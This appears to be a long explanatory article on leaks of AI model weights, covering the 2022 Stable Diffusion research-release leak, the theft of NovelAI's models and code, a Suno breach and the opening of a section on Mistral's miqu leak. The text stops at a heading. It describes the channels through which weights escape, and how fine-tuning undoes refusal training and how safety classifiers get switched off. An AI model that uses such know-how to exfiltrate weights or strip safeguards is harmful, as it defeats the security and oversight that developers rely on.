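# Leaks of AI model weights through early-access customers and restricted research releases

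## What does it mean for model weights to leak?

A weight leak happens when the learned numbers that make up an AI model reach people the model's owner has not authorised to have them. Several companies have had such leaks since 2022. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, spread online in August 2022 while its makers still intended it only for approved researchers. Two months later, intruders took the image models of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and pictures. In January 2024, an employee of an early-access customer (a business that receives a model before general availability) posted an older language model by the French developer Mistral.

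Developers now face requests to show unreleased models to outsiders, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues for giving outside evaluators deeper access than they usually get. People cite past leaks on both sides of the debate over how tightly to control access to a model. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) cites them in calling for much stronger security around weights, while the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review written for governments, cites them in advising developers of closed models to plan for the weights leaking anyway.

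### What is in the file

A neural network turns its input into numbers, transforms them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into words or pixels. The weights are the numbers that each layer multiplies by and adds. Training starts with more or less random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to give better outputs on a huge collection of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. RAND stresses that everything expensive about a model ends up in its weights: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing power. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

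Developers save the weights to disk during training, and each saved file is called a checkpoint. One project can produce many checkpoints, including half-trained versions, the finished model, and later versions with extra training for conversation. Any of these can leak, so a leaked file may not be the version customers know, or even one the developer meant to sell.

### Why holding the file is enough

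RAND lists only two things that someone who has stolen a model's weights still needs to use them. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The other is the architecture, the fixed plan of the layers that the weights fit into, which a competent engineer may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. Smaller models need only modest computing power. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Stable Diffusion ran on consumer graphics cards with under 10 GB of memory and made a picture in a few seconds.

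The holder can also change the model. Much of a commercial chatbot's protection comes from filters that screen requests and answers on the company's servers. These filters either don't come with the weights or come as a separate program that the holder can switch off. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer trained the model to refuse certain requests. Further training, or fine-tuning, on a small set of new examples can undo those. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) reviewed the methods meant to prevent this and found that the best withstood several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when other researchers attacked them. Some newer methods may last for thousands of steps, but they add that an attack of that length might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

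People also fine-tune models for ordinary purposes, such as writing in a certain style or learning a certain subject, or merge them with other models. Either produces a derivative model that can circulate separately from the original. Casper and colleagues wrote about models that developers publish on purpose, but these methods work the same way however someone got the file.

Model weights are easy to copy. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) put weight files at usually under 256 GB, small enough to share easily and without trace, and predicted frequent leaks for that reason. A year later, RAND noted that the largest models already ran to terabytes, which should make unauthorised copying easier to notice or block. Moving several terabytes out of a guarded data centre ought to set off an alarm, but that alarm wouldn't detect later copies made between outsiders' disks. Since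 a thief takes only a copy, the owner's file also stays in place and nothing looks missing.

### Making the file smaller

Size is also less fixed than it looks, because of quantization: storing each weight with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. Models commonly leave training with 16 bits per weight. For a language model with 69 billion weights, the sums go like this:

- At 16 bits: 69 billion × 16 = 1,104 billion bits. There are 8 bits in a byte, so the file takes 138 GB.
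- At 5 bits: 69 billion × 5 = 345 billion bits, or about 43 GB.

On a home connection of 100 megabits per second, the download drops from about three hours to just under one. Real "5-bit" files are somewhat larger. The documentation for *quantize*, the compression tool in llama.cpp, a popular free program for running language models, lists two such formats of Meta's Llama 2 70B at 5.50 and 5.65 bits per weight. With 69 billion weights, the files are 47 to 49 GB.

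The extra bits mostly store information needed to recover the weights. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes the simplest formats, in which the program takes the weights in blocks of 32, finds a scale for each block, divides each weight by that scale and rounds to the nearest whole number. With 5 bits there are 32 whole numbers available, from −16 to 15. If the scale is 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 becomes 3.37, which rounds to 3. When the model runs, the program multiplies 3 by the scale and gets 0.03. The file therefore has to hold the scale for every block as well as the whole numbers, and some formats also keep a few sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Each bit removed roughly doubles the typical rounding error.

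Compression to as few as about 4 bits per weight mostly leaves the model's performance intact. Kurt compressed one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, in 13 formats and ran each version through five standard tests. A 5-bit format cut the file size by 64% and lowered the average score from 69.47 to 69.36. The most aggressive 3-bit format cut the size by 77%, but the average fell to 65.49 and the score on school mathematics problems fell from 77.63 to 68.31. The loss at 5 bits is probably within the noise of the tests, since another 5-bit format scored slightly above the original. One small model can't show that the same holds for all others, but these results suggest that a leaked compressed copy can be nearly as useful as the original.

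Someone who has only the 5-bit file can't restore the digits lost in rounding. A quantized leak therefore gives the public a slightly degraded version of the owner's model, but one that more people have the hardware to run.

### Where copies sit before they leak

A leak's distribution channel is the way the file was stored or shared before it got out. There are five distinct channels.

Every model starts out in its owner's private repositories, where staff keep code and checkpoints. RAND observes that most work with weights doesn't require reading them out in full, so a company can put them behind interfaces that resist copying. Without such interfaces, any intruder or employee who gets into the repositories can copy the model.

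A developer can also give a model's weights to a customer to run in-house, usually to win business from companies that will not send their data to another company's servers. The developer then has only a contract to control what happens to the weights, and one careless employee with access to them could cause a leak.

Researchers more often get a gated release, in which only approved applicants who accept terms can download the weights. These releases are usually on a hosting site, the best known being Hugging Face, which holds more than two million models. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, applicants must share at least a username and an email address with the model's authors, who can ask for more; access goes to individual users, never to a whole organisation; and gating is commonly used to offer early research models before a wider release. Meta requires applicants for its Llama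 models to fill in a form and accept a licence, then takes up to a few days to review them. Stable Diffusion was also gated at first, and Stability AI told researchers that Hugging Face would host the weights for them "once you get access". All these checks happen before the download. Afterwards, an approved applicant has the same file as the developer and can pass it on. People came to expect this problem with gated releases after Meta's LLaMA leaked on 3 March 2023, a week after the company had announced it for approved researchers, according to the chronology in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025).

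Weights can also leak from a hosting site before a planned release. A developer may upload the files to a private repository some days ahead, then make it public at the announced time. Until then, the weights are already on the server from which the public will download them, and a single wrong setting can release them early.

The last channel is a co-developer. Stability AI said that Patrick Esser of the company Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich led the Stable Diffusion project, with support from several other groups. In a project like that, more than one organisation can hold a full copy of the weights, and each may think it has the right to publish them. Whether publication counts as a leak depends on who owned the model and what the partners had agreed, and their accounts may differ.

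### Hosted access

In all of these channels, a complete copy of the file sits where somebody could take it or pass it on. With hosted access, by contrast, the user sends a request to the developer's servers, the model runs there, and only the output comes back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* orders the options from least to most open. It starts with models that outsiders can't use at all, followed by apps such as the image generator Midjourney, an API (an interface through which other programs can send requests), an API that lets customers fine-tune the model, and then weights that anyone can download. No customer receives the file at any level before that. The list leaves out gated release, in which the developer gives the file only to a chosen few, and a good deal of the trouble has come from such releases.

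The same distinction applies to early-access customers. Those who test an unreleased model through a hosted service can leak screenshots or gossip about how good it is, while those who have the files can leak the model itself.

The level of access matters for outside evaluators too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes most current third-party evaluations as black-box, meaning that evaluators can query the model and read its outputs but can't inspect its internals. These evaluators have no weights to lose. Charnock and colleagues distinguish this from grey-box access, which shows some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and white-box access, which adds full views of the internal computation and the ability to fine-tune. They think a leak by an evaluator is unlikely, but they list theft of the weights among the risks of giving evaluators deeper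 access without safeguards.

Developers can, however, give evaluators deep access without handing over the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed that evaluators send their analyses to the developer's servers through a purpose-built API, or work in a secured room on the developer's premises. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build an API that is thorough, flexible and secure. Certain outputs, such as the products of weights and the signals passing through them, might let a recipient reconstruct the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that even ordinary next-word probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions. Hosted access therefore still carries some risk, but reconstructing weights takes skill and intent, while someone who has the file can upload it without skill and even by accident.

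### Leaks of other things

News reports about AI leaks often concern something other than weights. In 2026, for example, an update to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, exposed the tool's source code, but the people who copied it got no part of the Claude model that the tool uses. RAND treats code, architecture and training data separately from weights for a related reason. An architecture is harder to guard because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize, but a rival who has it must still pay the full cost of training.

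Documents about a model can also leak without its weights. In March 2026, unpublished Anthropic material describing a model called Mythos became public. Readers learned that the company was testing the model and some of what to expect from it, but they could not use it.

Leaking a login credential comes closer to leaking the weights. AMD's setup guide *Create a Hugging Face token* tells users that they need a token, a kind of password for programs, to download gated models, and warns them not to leave it in plain text in their code. If a researcher with access to a gated model publishes a script that contains their token, the credential has leaked. The weights leak too if a stranger uses the token to download them before the researcher cancels it. Cancelling the token afterwards doesn't remove the stranger's copy.

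## How did Stable Diffusion get out before its public release?

Stable Diffusion leaked partway through a planned two-stage release in August 2022. Its makers released the weights first to academic researchers and then, twelve days later, to everyone. Between the two stages, the weights appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board.

Stable Diffusion came out of a university group that was used to publishing its work. According to the High Court's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a copyright and trade mark case, Robin Rombach's group at LMU Munich put the code and weights of an earlier image generator online in December 2021, and an updated version in April 2022. For Stable Diffusion, Rombach made an agreement with Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, that let him and a colleague use the company's Amazon cloud computing. Restricting the weights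 to researchers, even briefly, was more cautious than the group's earlier releases.

The main dates are these:

- 10 August: Stability AI announced that it would make the model available to researchers, with Hugging Face hosting the weights. Kirn (2022), in *Stable Diffusion, generative AI tool, now available in public release*, reported that the code was out and that academic researchers could get access.
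- 17 August: The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has this date for the leak on 4chan and the misuse that followed. The date is approximate, and other accounts put the leak about two days later.
- 22 August: Stability AI and the developers released the weights to the public under a new licence. Mostaque wrote on Twitter that he was "delighted", as PetaPixel's *Open Source AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Released to the Public* (2022) reported the next day.

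The restriction therefore held for seven to nine days, and the model leaked three to five days before the public could legitimately download it.

### What the researchers agreed to

The developers published the code on 10 August and held back only the weights. *stable diffusion* (Rombach, 2022), the first upload of that code, included the terms for receiving the weights. Recipients could use the weights only for research. They could not use them to make harmful or offensive content, and they could not pass them on "directly or indirectly" without the authors' explicit consent. The model card, a document describing the model's uses and limits, listed kinds of misuse, including impersonating people without their consent.

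Before its public release, Stable Diffusion was available on request for academic research. 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* reported that the team restricted access to prevent misuse and harm, and that it planned a later public release under a more permissive licence.

About a thousand people got access to Stable Diffusion before its public release. The French AI news site ActuIA put the number at about 1,000 researchers, and ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* put it at "just over a thousand". More people may have been able to reach a copy, since researchers often keep large files on servers they share with colleagues.

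These researchers could download three checkpoints, v1-1, v1-2 and v1-3. The public release added a fourth, v1-4, which was only slightly further along. A training step is one adjustment of the weights, made here after the model had processed a batch of 2,048 images. From the step counts in Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, the upload that accompanied the public release, the totals are:

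- v1-1: 237,000 steps on small images and 194,000 on larger ones, or 431,000.
- v1-2: another 515,000, or 946,000 in all.
- v1-3: another 195,000 on top of v1-2, or 1,141,000 in all.
- v1-4: another 225,000 on top of v1-2, or 1,171,000 in all.

The newest research checkpoint, v1-3, had thus received 97% of the training that went into the public one, so anyone who leaked it was leaking nearly the finished model. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the public version, v1.4, as having "a few extra training steps".

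### Who else had the files

The approved researchers were the largest group with copies of the weights, but not the only one. LMU Munich, Runway and Stability AI, which had worked on the model together, were all in a position to hold the weights, and so was Hugging Face, as the host. Stability AI also thanked engineers at CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, for helping prepare the public release, work that may have required a copy. ActuIA also lists the research groups EleutherAI and LAION as collaborators, but it's unclear whether either had the weights before the release.

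Stability AI also had a commercial arrangement with NovelAI, whose own image models intruders stole that October. According to Analytics India Magazine's *When Stability AI Went Rogue On Reddit Rampage*, the arrangement gave NovelAI early access to the image generator to build into its subscription service. The article doesn't give a date or specify whether NovelAI received files or used the model on Stability AI's servers. NovelAI later had its own version of Stable Diffusion, which it would have needed the weights to make, but it could have used the public weights after 22 August.

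By far the largest group of early users was the more than 10,000 people testing the model for Stability AI on the chat service Discord, who were making 1.7 million images a day. They had only hosted access, with no copy of the model, so none of them could have posted it on 4chan.

Because so many organisations were involved, it isn't obvious whose permission the leaker needed. News reports usually attribute Stable Diffusion to Stability AI, which announced both stages of the release. However, the research terms reserved all rights to "the authors", and the licence of 22 August names Rombach, Esser and other contributors as the copyright holders, so on paper the leaker needed the developers' permission. According to PPC Land's *high court rules stable diffusion training does not infringe copyright*, the High Court later made a similar distinction about liability, holding Stability AI responsible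 for the versions on the company's own platforms but not for the release on the Munich group's GitHub page. The question of who could publish the model came up again when Runway released version 1.5 itself.

### Did an approved researcher leak it?

One of the thousand researchers probably passed the weights on. This is the usual explanation, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

The timing is one reason to believe that an outsider with early access leaked the weights. The developers had trained the model earlier in the summer, and copies had existed inside the project for weeks without any known leak. The weights were on 4chan within about a week of outsiders getting access. Later leaks of other research-only models, including Meta's LLaMA and Stability AI's own SDXL 0.9, also make this explanation more plausible.

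The other reason to suspect a researcher is that researchers probably outnumbered everyone else who had the files. If 50 people in the developing groups and partner companies had copies, and everyone with a copy was equally likely to leak it, the chance that one of the 1,000 researchers was responsible would be 1,000 in 1,050, or about 95%. But the 50 is a guess, and the assumption of equal likelihood is doubtful because people's motives and carefulness vary. An employee of a partner company might have been more or less likely to leak the model than an academic who had just applied for it by name.

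The timing of the mid-August leak is also weaker evidence than it looks. Stability AI was preparing the public release with Hugging Face and CoreWeave during the same weeks, so more copies may have been moving between companies, and one of those copies could have leaked.

Knowing which version leaked could have helped show whether it came from the research release. Researchers never received v1-4, so if that was the leaked checkpoint, it came from somewhere else. A researcher could have leaked v1-3, but so could anyone in the groups that developed the model. Neither the AI Incident Database nor ActuIA identifies the checkpoint or the leaker, and the 4chan post would have been little help in identifying the leaker because users there post anonymously.

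Even if the weights came from the research release, a researcher may not have leaked them on purpose. An outsider could have copied them from a badly protected university server or downloaded them with a researcher's stolen access token.

### Why it spread so quickly

On 10 August, the developers published the model's architecture, the program for running it and installation instructions, so people who found the weights a week later needed only a computer that could run them.

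That computer could be a modest one because of the way the model works. It has three main parts:

- A text encoder turns the user's description into numbers.
- An image network starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, using those numbers as a guide. By default it takes 50 steps.
- An autoencoder, which has learned to compress images and restore them, turns the result into a full-sized picture.

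The autoencoder reduces the amount of data the image network has to process. A 512 × 512 pixel picture with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers. The autoencoder shrinks each side by a factor of eight and keeps four values per remaining point, which makes 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers. The image network works only on this compressed version, so each of the 50 steps handles 48 times fewer numbers than it would at full size.

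The network is also small. *README from CompVis/stable-diffusion*, the Munich group's instructions for users, lists 860 million weights for the image network and 123 million for the text encoder, or 983 million in total. At 32 bits per weight, the file is about 3.9 GB, plus a little for the autoencoder, and at 16 bits it would be half that. Downloading 3.9 GB takes a little over five minutes on a home connection of 100 megabits per second.

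By the public release, Stability AI had also cut the graphics memory that the model needed from about 10 GB to 6.9 GB. Many people who played computer games already owned a suitable graphics card. They could download and run the model without repeating its training, which, according to Rombach's model card, took 150,000 hours of processor time on 256 data-centre chips, or about 24 days with all of them running.

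### Misuse before the release

Incident 314 is the main record of what people did with the leaked model. According to the entry, 4chan users reportedly used it to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, and the harmed parties were those celebrities and Stability AI. ActuIA similarly describes images of naked public figures and pornographic scenes.

This almost certainly happened, but it is poorly documented. The database entry is based on a single press report, a TechCrunch article about the model's rapid uptake "in its first week". The entry doesn't record how many images people made, how many victims there were, or how much of this took place before 22 August rather than just after. An automated system also classified the incident as "post-deployment", although the leak came before the release.

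Some of the same material was appearing without the leak. In *Stable Diffusion A Model To Rival DALL E 2 With Fewer Restrictions*, written around mid-August, the software company Weights & Biases noted that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of nudes, current military conflicts, and political and religious figures in incongruous situations. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that the hosted version restricted sexual and violent prompts, but that the version people could run themselves would drop those restrictions. The makers intended the public release to be unrestricted in the same way, so the leak gave 4chan users this access shortly before everyone else.

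Stability AI did not mention the leak when it announced the public release. It said it had been "working hard to ensure a safe and ethical release", using what it had learned from its testers, and asked people to use the model ethically and legally. In the same post, it introduced a safety classifier, which checks finished pictures and removes unwanted ones.

### What the leak changed

The leak gave people unauthorised access to the model for only a few days, and after the public release there was no reason to try to recover the copies. The licence of 22 August gave everyone a permanent, irrevocable right to copy and share the weights, including commercially, provided they passed on a list of banned uses. It also covered the older checkpoints, which the developers now offered to the public alongside v1-4. If the leaked file was one of those, sharing it broke the developers' terms on 17 August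 but was allowed five days later.

People who downloaded the model from 4chan missed some protections. With the public release, the developers added the safety classifier to their program for running Stable Diffusion, along with an invisible watermark to help others recognise its pictures as machine-made. Early users of the leaked weights had the older program, which had neither. They also hadn't accepted any terms, whereas the public licence forbade harassment and the exploitation of minors. But all of these protections were easy to avoid after the release too. Stability AI wrote that users could "readily" adjust the classifier, ActuIA reported that they could turn it off, and CDM, a site about digital music and art, expected some artists to bypass it.

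The misuse continued after the public release. The OECD's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Used for Non-Consensual Pornography and Misinformation*, an automatically written summary of news reports from around 24 August, describes fake celebrity nudes and realistic fake photographs, and notes that Reddit banned several forums for distributing such images. By then anyone could download the model legally. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, saw this as its crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E, writing that "they released the whole thing." The leak gave a few people a head start of less than a week, so it is hard to attribute much of the later harm to it.

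The leak may have brought the public release forward, but the evidence is too vague to tell. On 10 August Stability AI promised a public release "soon". About a week later, ETCentric reported that the company expected it "in the coming weeks", and the release came within days of that report. Stability AI may have hurried because of the leak, or the model may simply have been ready.

The makers clearly lost the chance to change their minds about releasing the model. One purpose of releasing a model in stages is to learn from the first group of users before giving it to a second. If the researchers had found a serious problem in their second week with the model, Stability AI and the developers could have postponed the official release, but the weights would still have been on 4chan.

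## How were NovelAI's models taken?

Intruders took NovelAI's image models from the company's own repositories on 6 October 2022, three days after the company began selling access to them. No customer or outside researcher had received the weights; subscribers could use the models only through a hosted service.

### What NovelAI sold

NovelAI, which belongs to the Delaware-based company Anlatan, started in June 2021 as a subscription service that helped people write stories. Its image generator, NovelAI Diffusion, followed on 3 October 2022. Anlatan built it by training Stable Diffusion further on anime pictures, many of them from Danbooru, a website where users upload such pictures and tag them by hair colour, clothing, pose and other features. Subscribers could ask for a picture by listing tags, some of which described quality instead of content. When a Reddit user asked why every prompt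 seemed to contain the word "masterpiece", NovelAI's community manager, ainiwaffles, explained that it made the model draw on its higher-quality training data.

NovelAI's choice of training pictures was unpopular from the start. Many pictures on Danbooru were reposts of work artists had published elsewhere, and Danbooru's operators said they did not condone what the company was doing. Nieman Lab cites the lawyer Kazuyasu Shiraishi, who thought lawsuits against AI firms were unlikely to succeed in Japan, where a 2018 law allows developers to train models on copyrighted material without permission.

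NovelAI wrote in its technical post *NovelAI Improvements on Stable Diffusion* (2022) that it had access to the Stable Diffusion models "for research purposes" before their launch. It probably had the files themselves, because its researchers tried to teach the model new concepts by training an embedding, a short list of numbers that stands in for a word in the prompt. This requires tracing errors backwards through the model's layers, which an ordinary hosted service doesn't allow. Analytics India Magazine described NovelAI and Stability AI as business partners, but Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied it in October 2022. According to imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque* (2022), an edited transcript of a public question session, he said that neither company paid the other.

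### What the company had added

Anyone could download Stable Diffusion for free by then, so the value of NovelAI's version came from its extra training and several design changes.

Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, passes a prompt through a stack of layers, and the image network normally uses the output of the last one. One of NovelAI's changes was to use the second-to-last layer instead, as Google had done with a different encoder in its image generator Imagen. CLIP was built to judge how well a caption matches a picture, for which it condenses the whole caption into one short list of numbers. Its last layer changes the numbers abruptly to prepare for this, and NovelAI found that the layer before it kept separate details apart better. One test prompt was "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress". Miku is a virtual pop singer with turquoise hair, but for part of the training the model tended to make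 her hair and eyes red too, especially when it used the last layer. The change helped only when the model was trained with it. When NovelAI fed the earlier layer's output to the original Stable Diffusion without further training, the pictures matched their prompts slightly less well.

NovelAI also trained the model on pictures of different shapes. The makers of image generators usually cropped a square out of the middle of each training picture, so the models learned to draw people without heads or feet. Cropping also made some of the labels wrong, since a picture tagged "crown" might no longer have a crown in it. The obstacle to using whole pictures is that graphics chips process a batch at a time, and every picture in a batch must be the same size. NovelAI therefore sorted its pictures into groups by shape, which it called buckets, and filled each batch from a single bucket. It worked out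 the bucket sizes like this:

- Start with a width of 256 pixels and go up in steps of 64 to 1,024.
- For each width, find the greatest height, up to 1,024, that keeps the area within 512 × 768 = 393,216 pixels.
- Do the same with width and height swapped, remove duplicates, and add a 512 × 512 square.

For example, a width of 384 pixels allows a height of 393,216 ÷ 384 = 1,024 pixels, which suits a standing figure, and a width of 512 allows a height of 768. The program put each picture in the bucket closest to its shape and then usually had to trim fewer than 32 pixels. For each batch, it picked a bucket at random, favouring those with more pictures left so that the unusual shapes didn't run out early in training.

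The hypernetworks mattered most in the dispute that followed the leak. NovelAI used the term for a small neural network that plugs into a large one and changes the style or subject matter of its output. Stable Diffusion's image network receives the prompt through cross-attention layers. Each layer computes two sets of numbers from the prompt: keys, which determine how strongly each word affects each part of the picture, and values, which determine what the word contributes. NovelAI's hypernetworks adjusted the keys and values and left the rest of the model unchanged. The company reported that this worked as well as fine-tuning or better in some cases, particularly with few example pictures, because fine-tuning on a small collection tends to damage what the model has already learned.

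Because of these changes, anyone who wanted the same pictures as a subscriber needed the weights and also a program that read the right CLIP layer and applied the hypernetworks in the right places. NovelAI's own code did both, and the intruders had taken that too.

### What the intruders took

NovelAI announced that on 6 October someone had gained unauthorised access to its repositories on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and to other repositories. The company said that some of its software and source code had leaked, according to *新闻* ("News"), a page in novelai.dev's unofficial Chinese user guide to the models.

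Anlatan was more explicit about the weights in November, when it was asking websites to remove copies. A Hugging Face forum user posted what appear to be two of its notices to Google, dated 12 November, under the title *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* ("suspected copyright infringement"). The company complains in them of the "unlawful distribution of leaked checkpoint" files. Others in the forum dismissed the user as a spammer, but the post links to copies of the notices in Lumen, a public database of such requests. Hugging Face's own collection, *takedown-notices*, also includes a notice from NovelAI dated 22 November.

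The best evidence is a notice of 30 November that GitHub (2022) published. In it, Anlatan accused a user of distributing "our model and development code" for the second time, and of copying part of the system that ran its service, which it called hydra. It said the original code was in a private repository that the user was not allowed to access. The notice is more reliable than forum posts because whoever files one swears to its accuracy under penalty of perjury.

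The company confirmed the theft of code and at least some model weights. The stolen files may also have included the text models from its story-writing service, but the notices are unclear because "our model" and checkpoint files "for NovelAI" could refer to either image or text models.

How the intruders got in is still unclear. Analytics India Magazine reported that a 4chan user had extracted the model "using an exploit on GitHub", but it gave no source. This is rather unlikely if it means a flaw in GitHub itself, since other companies' private code would have been exposed too. A stolen password or access key would be a simpler explanation, though that is a guess. The person who posted the files may not have been the one who broke in.

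GitHub rejects ordinary files over 100 MB, so a checkpoint of several gigabytes would normally be stored elsewhere, which fits the company's mention of other repositories. The intruders may have found a credential for that storage in the code, or they may have broken into GitHub and the other storage separately.

Either way, the weights were taken from NovelAI's own storage. Subscribers had only hosted access to the models, but the company still had to keep the weights where its staff and servers could reach them. Anyone who shares a model with a partner also depends on the security of that partner's storage. NovelAI had been working with Stable Diffusion before its release, so if the intruders had broken in a few months earlier, they might also have taken Stability AI's unreleased model.

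### How the files spread

According to Analytics India Magazine, people passed the model "all around the internet" and could soon make the pictures that NovelAI had reserved for paying users. The GitHub project named in Anlatan's notice of 30 November linked to the stolen files and, judging by its name, was meant for graphics cards with little memory. Anlatan listed 23 copies made by other GitHub users. The notices to Google concerned notebooks on Colab, a service that runs programs on Google's computers. A notebook there could fetch the leaked checkpoint and run it for anyone with a browser, even without a suitable graphics card.

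On 19 October, novelai.dev warned that links to various models were going dead and asked readers with spare capacity to host backups. The guide's readers had plainly decided that they were entitled to the files, or didn't much care whether they were. Some people pointed to NovelAI's own conduct, including one user in the Hugging Face thread who asked whether training a model on stolen art wasn't piracy too.

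### The dispute over AUTOMATIC1111

Many people who wanted to run the leaked model already had a program that could almost do it, a free interface for Stable Diffusion written by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. The interface, arguably the most popular of its kind, let people without technical training run Stable Diffusion from a web browser. Within days of the breach, AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks, so the program could use the ones leaked from NovelAI. An update on 11 October added a setting for the random noise used to make a picture, and users who set it to 31337 got results closer to those of the official service.

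NovelAI's developers believed the hypernetwork code must have come from their stolen source. Moderators of Stable Diffusion's Discord community passed this on to AUTOMATIC1111 and asked him to remove the feature. He refused, saying he had written the code himself and that hypernetworks were not unique to the leaked model. The moderators then banned him.

According to novelai.dev, he said in his defence that his code built on old, openly published research, that the function had been public since 21 December 2021, and that NovelAI had used his code. The Munich research group where Robin Rombach worked published the code of Stable Diffusion's predecessor that same month, so both sides may have started from the same public code. If so, a resemblance between their code would be weak evidence of copying.

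His countercharge was right. Mostaque said that NovelAI had copied some of the interface's code, withdrew it as soon as someone pointed this out, and apologised. Mostaque described the code as covered by the AGPL, a licence that requires anyone offering a modified program as an online service to share its source. He also called the interface "not open source" in the same answer, so its legal status was unclear. Under either description, NovelAI would not have been allowed to quietly put the code into a closed product.

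It is harder to say whether AUTOMATIC1111 copied anything from NovelAI. The main evidence against him is that the feature appeared so suddenly. NovelAI's hypernetworks were its own variation on the idea, so a program that could load them had to put the small networks in exactly the right places. But an experienced programmer could have worked out those places from a leaked hypernetwork without reading the stolen code, because a weights file normally labels each block of numbers and gives its dimensions. If he did it that way, he didn't copy code, but he still built the feature around stolen files.

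Stability AI objected to that too. Mostaque said that the company had a strict policy against supporting stolen code and could not support leaked models either, citing safety and the legal risk to people who used them. He said that Stable Diffusion's own weights had leaked when Stability AI released them to academics. He took personal responsibility for the ban and said that he had based it partly on private messages, so outsiders cannot judge it. He also said that AUTOMATIC1111 could appeal, and that Stability AI had not tried to have the program removed from GitHub.

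Stability AI went further on Reddit. It took control of the main Stable Diffusion forum from the volunteers who had been running it, and removed most of the moderators despite having promised to keep them. By 13 October, AUTOMATIC1111's interface had disappeared from the forum's guide for newcomers. Users were furious, and many saw AUTOMATIC1111 as one of their own. David Ha, who had joined Stability AI as head of strategy days earlier, announced that the company would give the forum back and admitted that it was still learning how to behave on social media. Coincidentally, Ha had introduced the original HyperNetworks in a 2016 paper, and NovelAI's post distinguishes its own hypernetworks from those.

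None of this did much to contain the leak. The interface stayed online with the disputed feature, and its developer kept adding to it.

### What the leak cost NovelAI

No public figures seem to exist on how many subscribers NovelAI lost, or how many people used the leaked model who would otherwise have paid. But the company lost its exclusivity almost at once. It had been selling the image generator for three days when the breach happened, and within another five days a free program could nearly match its output. By 9 November, users had also worked out how two of the service's extra features worked. "Enhance", for example, enlarged a picture by up to half and then ran it through the model again for 50 steps, with varying limits on how much the picture could change.

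The loss of the code, at least, may have been less serious. Mostaque said that NovelAI had been about to open-source its improvements anyway, he thought the following week, and that this was why it had just released a list of them. But he was describing another company's plans, and NovelAI's post doesn't mention the breach or any plan to publish code. Even if he was right, publishing methods gives away much less than publishing weights, because a competitor who reads about bucketing still has to collect the pictures and pay for the training.

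The business survived the breach. Five months later, in March 2023, the computing company CoreWeave named Anlatan as one of its first customers for Nvidia's new H100 chips, which were among the most sought-after hardware in the industry. By May, Anlatan was using a cluster of them to train its own text model, and it also kept adding features to the image generator. It had a second product to fall back on, and many subscribers presumably lacked the decent graphics card and patience needed to run the leaked model at home. But it might have grown faster without the leak, and the derivative models that people built from its weights continued to compete with it.

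### A similar breach at Suno

A comparable intrusion at Suno, a company whose models generate songs, came to light in July 2026. According to Engadget's *A hacker accessed Suno source code*, the hacker claimed to have infected an employee's computer with a worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, and used it to access the employee's GitHub credentials. The hacker then gave material to the news site 404 Media.

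The stolen material Engadget describes is source code and information about training data, with no sign of model weights. The material indicated that Suno had collected music and lyrics from YouTube Music, Deezer, Genius and stock music libraries, along with hundreds of thousands of podcasts. This was awkward for Suno, which was in a copyright dispute with record labels, although it had already admitted in a 2024 court filing that it trained on "tens of millions of recordings". A rival could learn something from the code about how Suno gathers its data, but nobody could use it to generate a song without the weights.

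Suno may have kept its weights in storage that the employee's credentials didn't open. Or the hacker may have had access to the weights but been interested only in the scraping, or may have copied them and kept quiet. Someone could have a copy even though none has appeared in public.

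## How did a Mistral model leak from an early-access customer?

In late January 2024, an unreleased Mistral language model appeared on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an employee of one of the company's early-access customers. Mistral had supplied this customer with the weights, so the leak didn't require a break-in like the one at NovelAI.

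The upload and Mensch's confirmation were about three days apart:

- 28 January, or close to it: A user called miqudev posted the files on Hugging Face. The same day, an anonymous user linked to them on 4chan. VentureBeat thought the two might be the same person.
- 29 January: Hobbyists were already running tests on the model.
- 30 January: A user called 152334H published a version converted to 16 bits per weight. The date comes from Featherless' *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024), a listing by a company that hosts models.
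- 31 January: Mensch confirmed the leak on X, formerly Twitter. Readers were discussing VentureBeat's report of it that evening under Slashdot's *Mistral Confirms New Open Source AI Model Nearing GPT-4 Performance*.

### The three files

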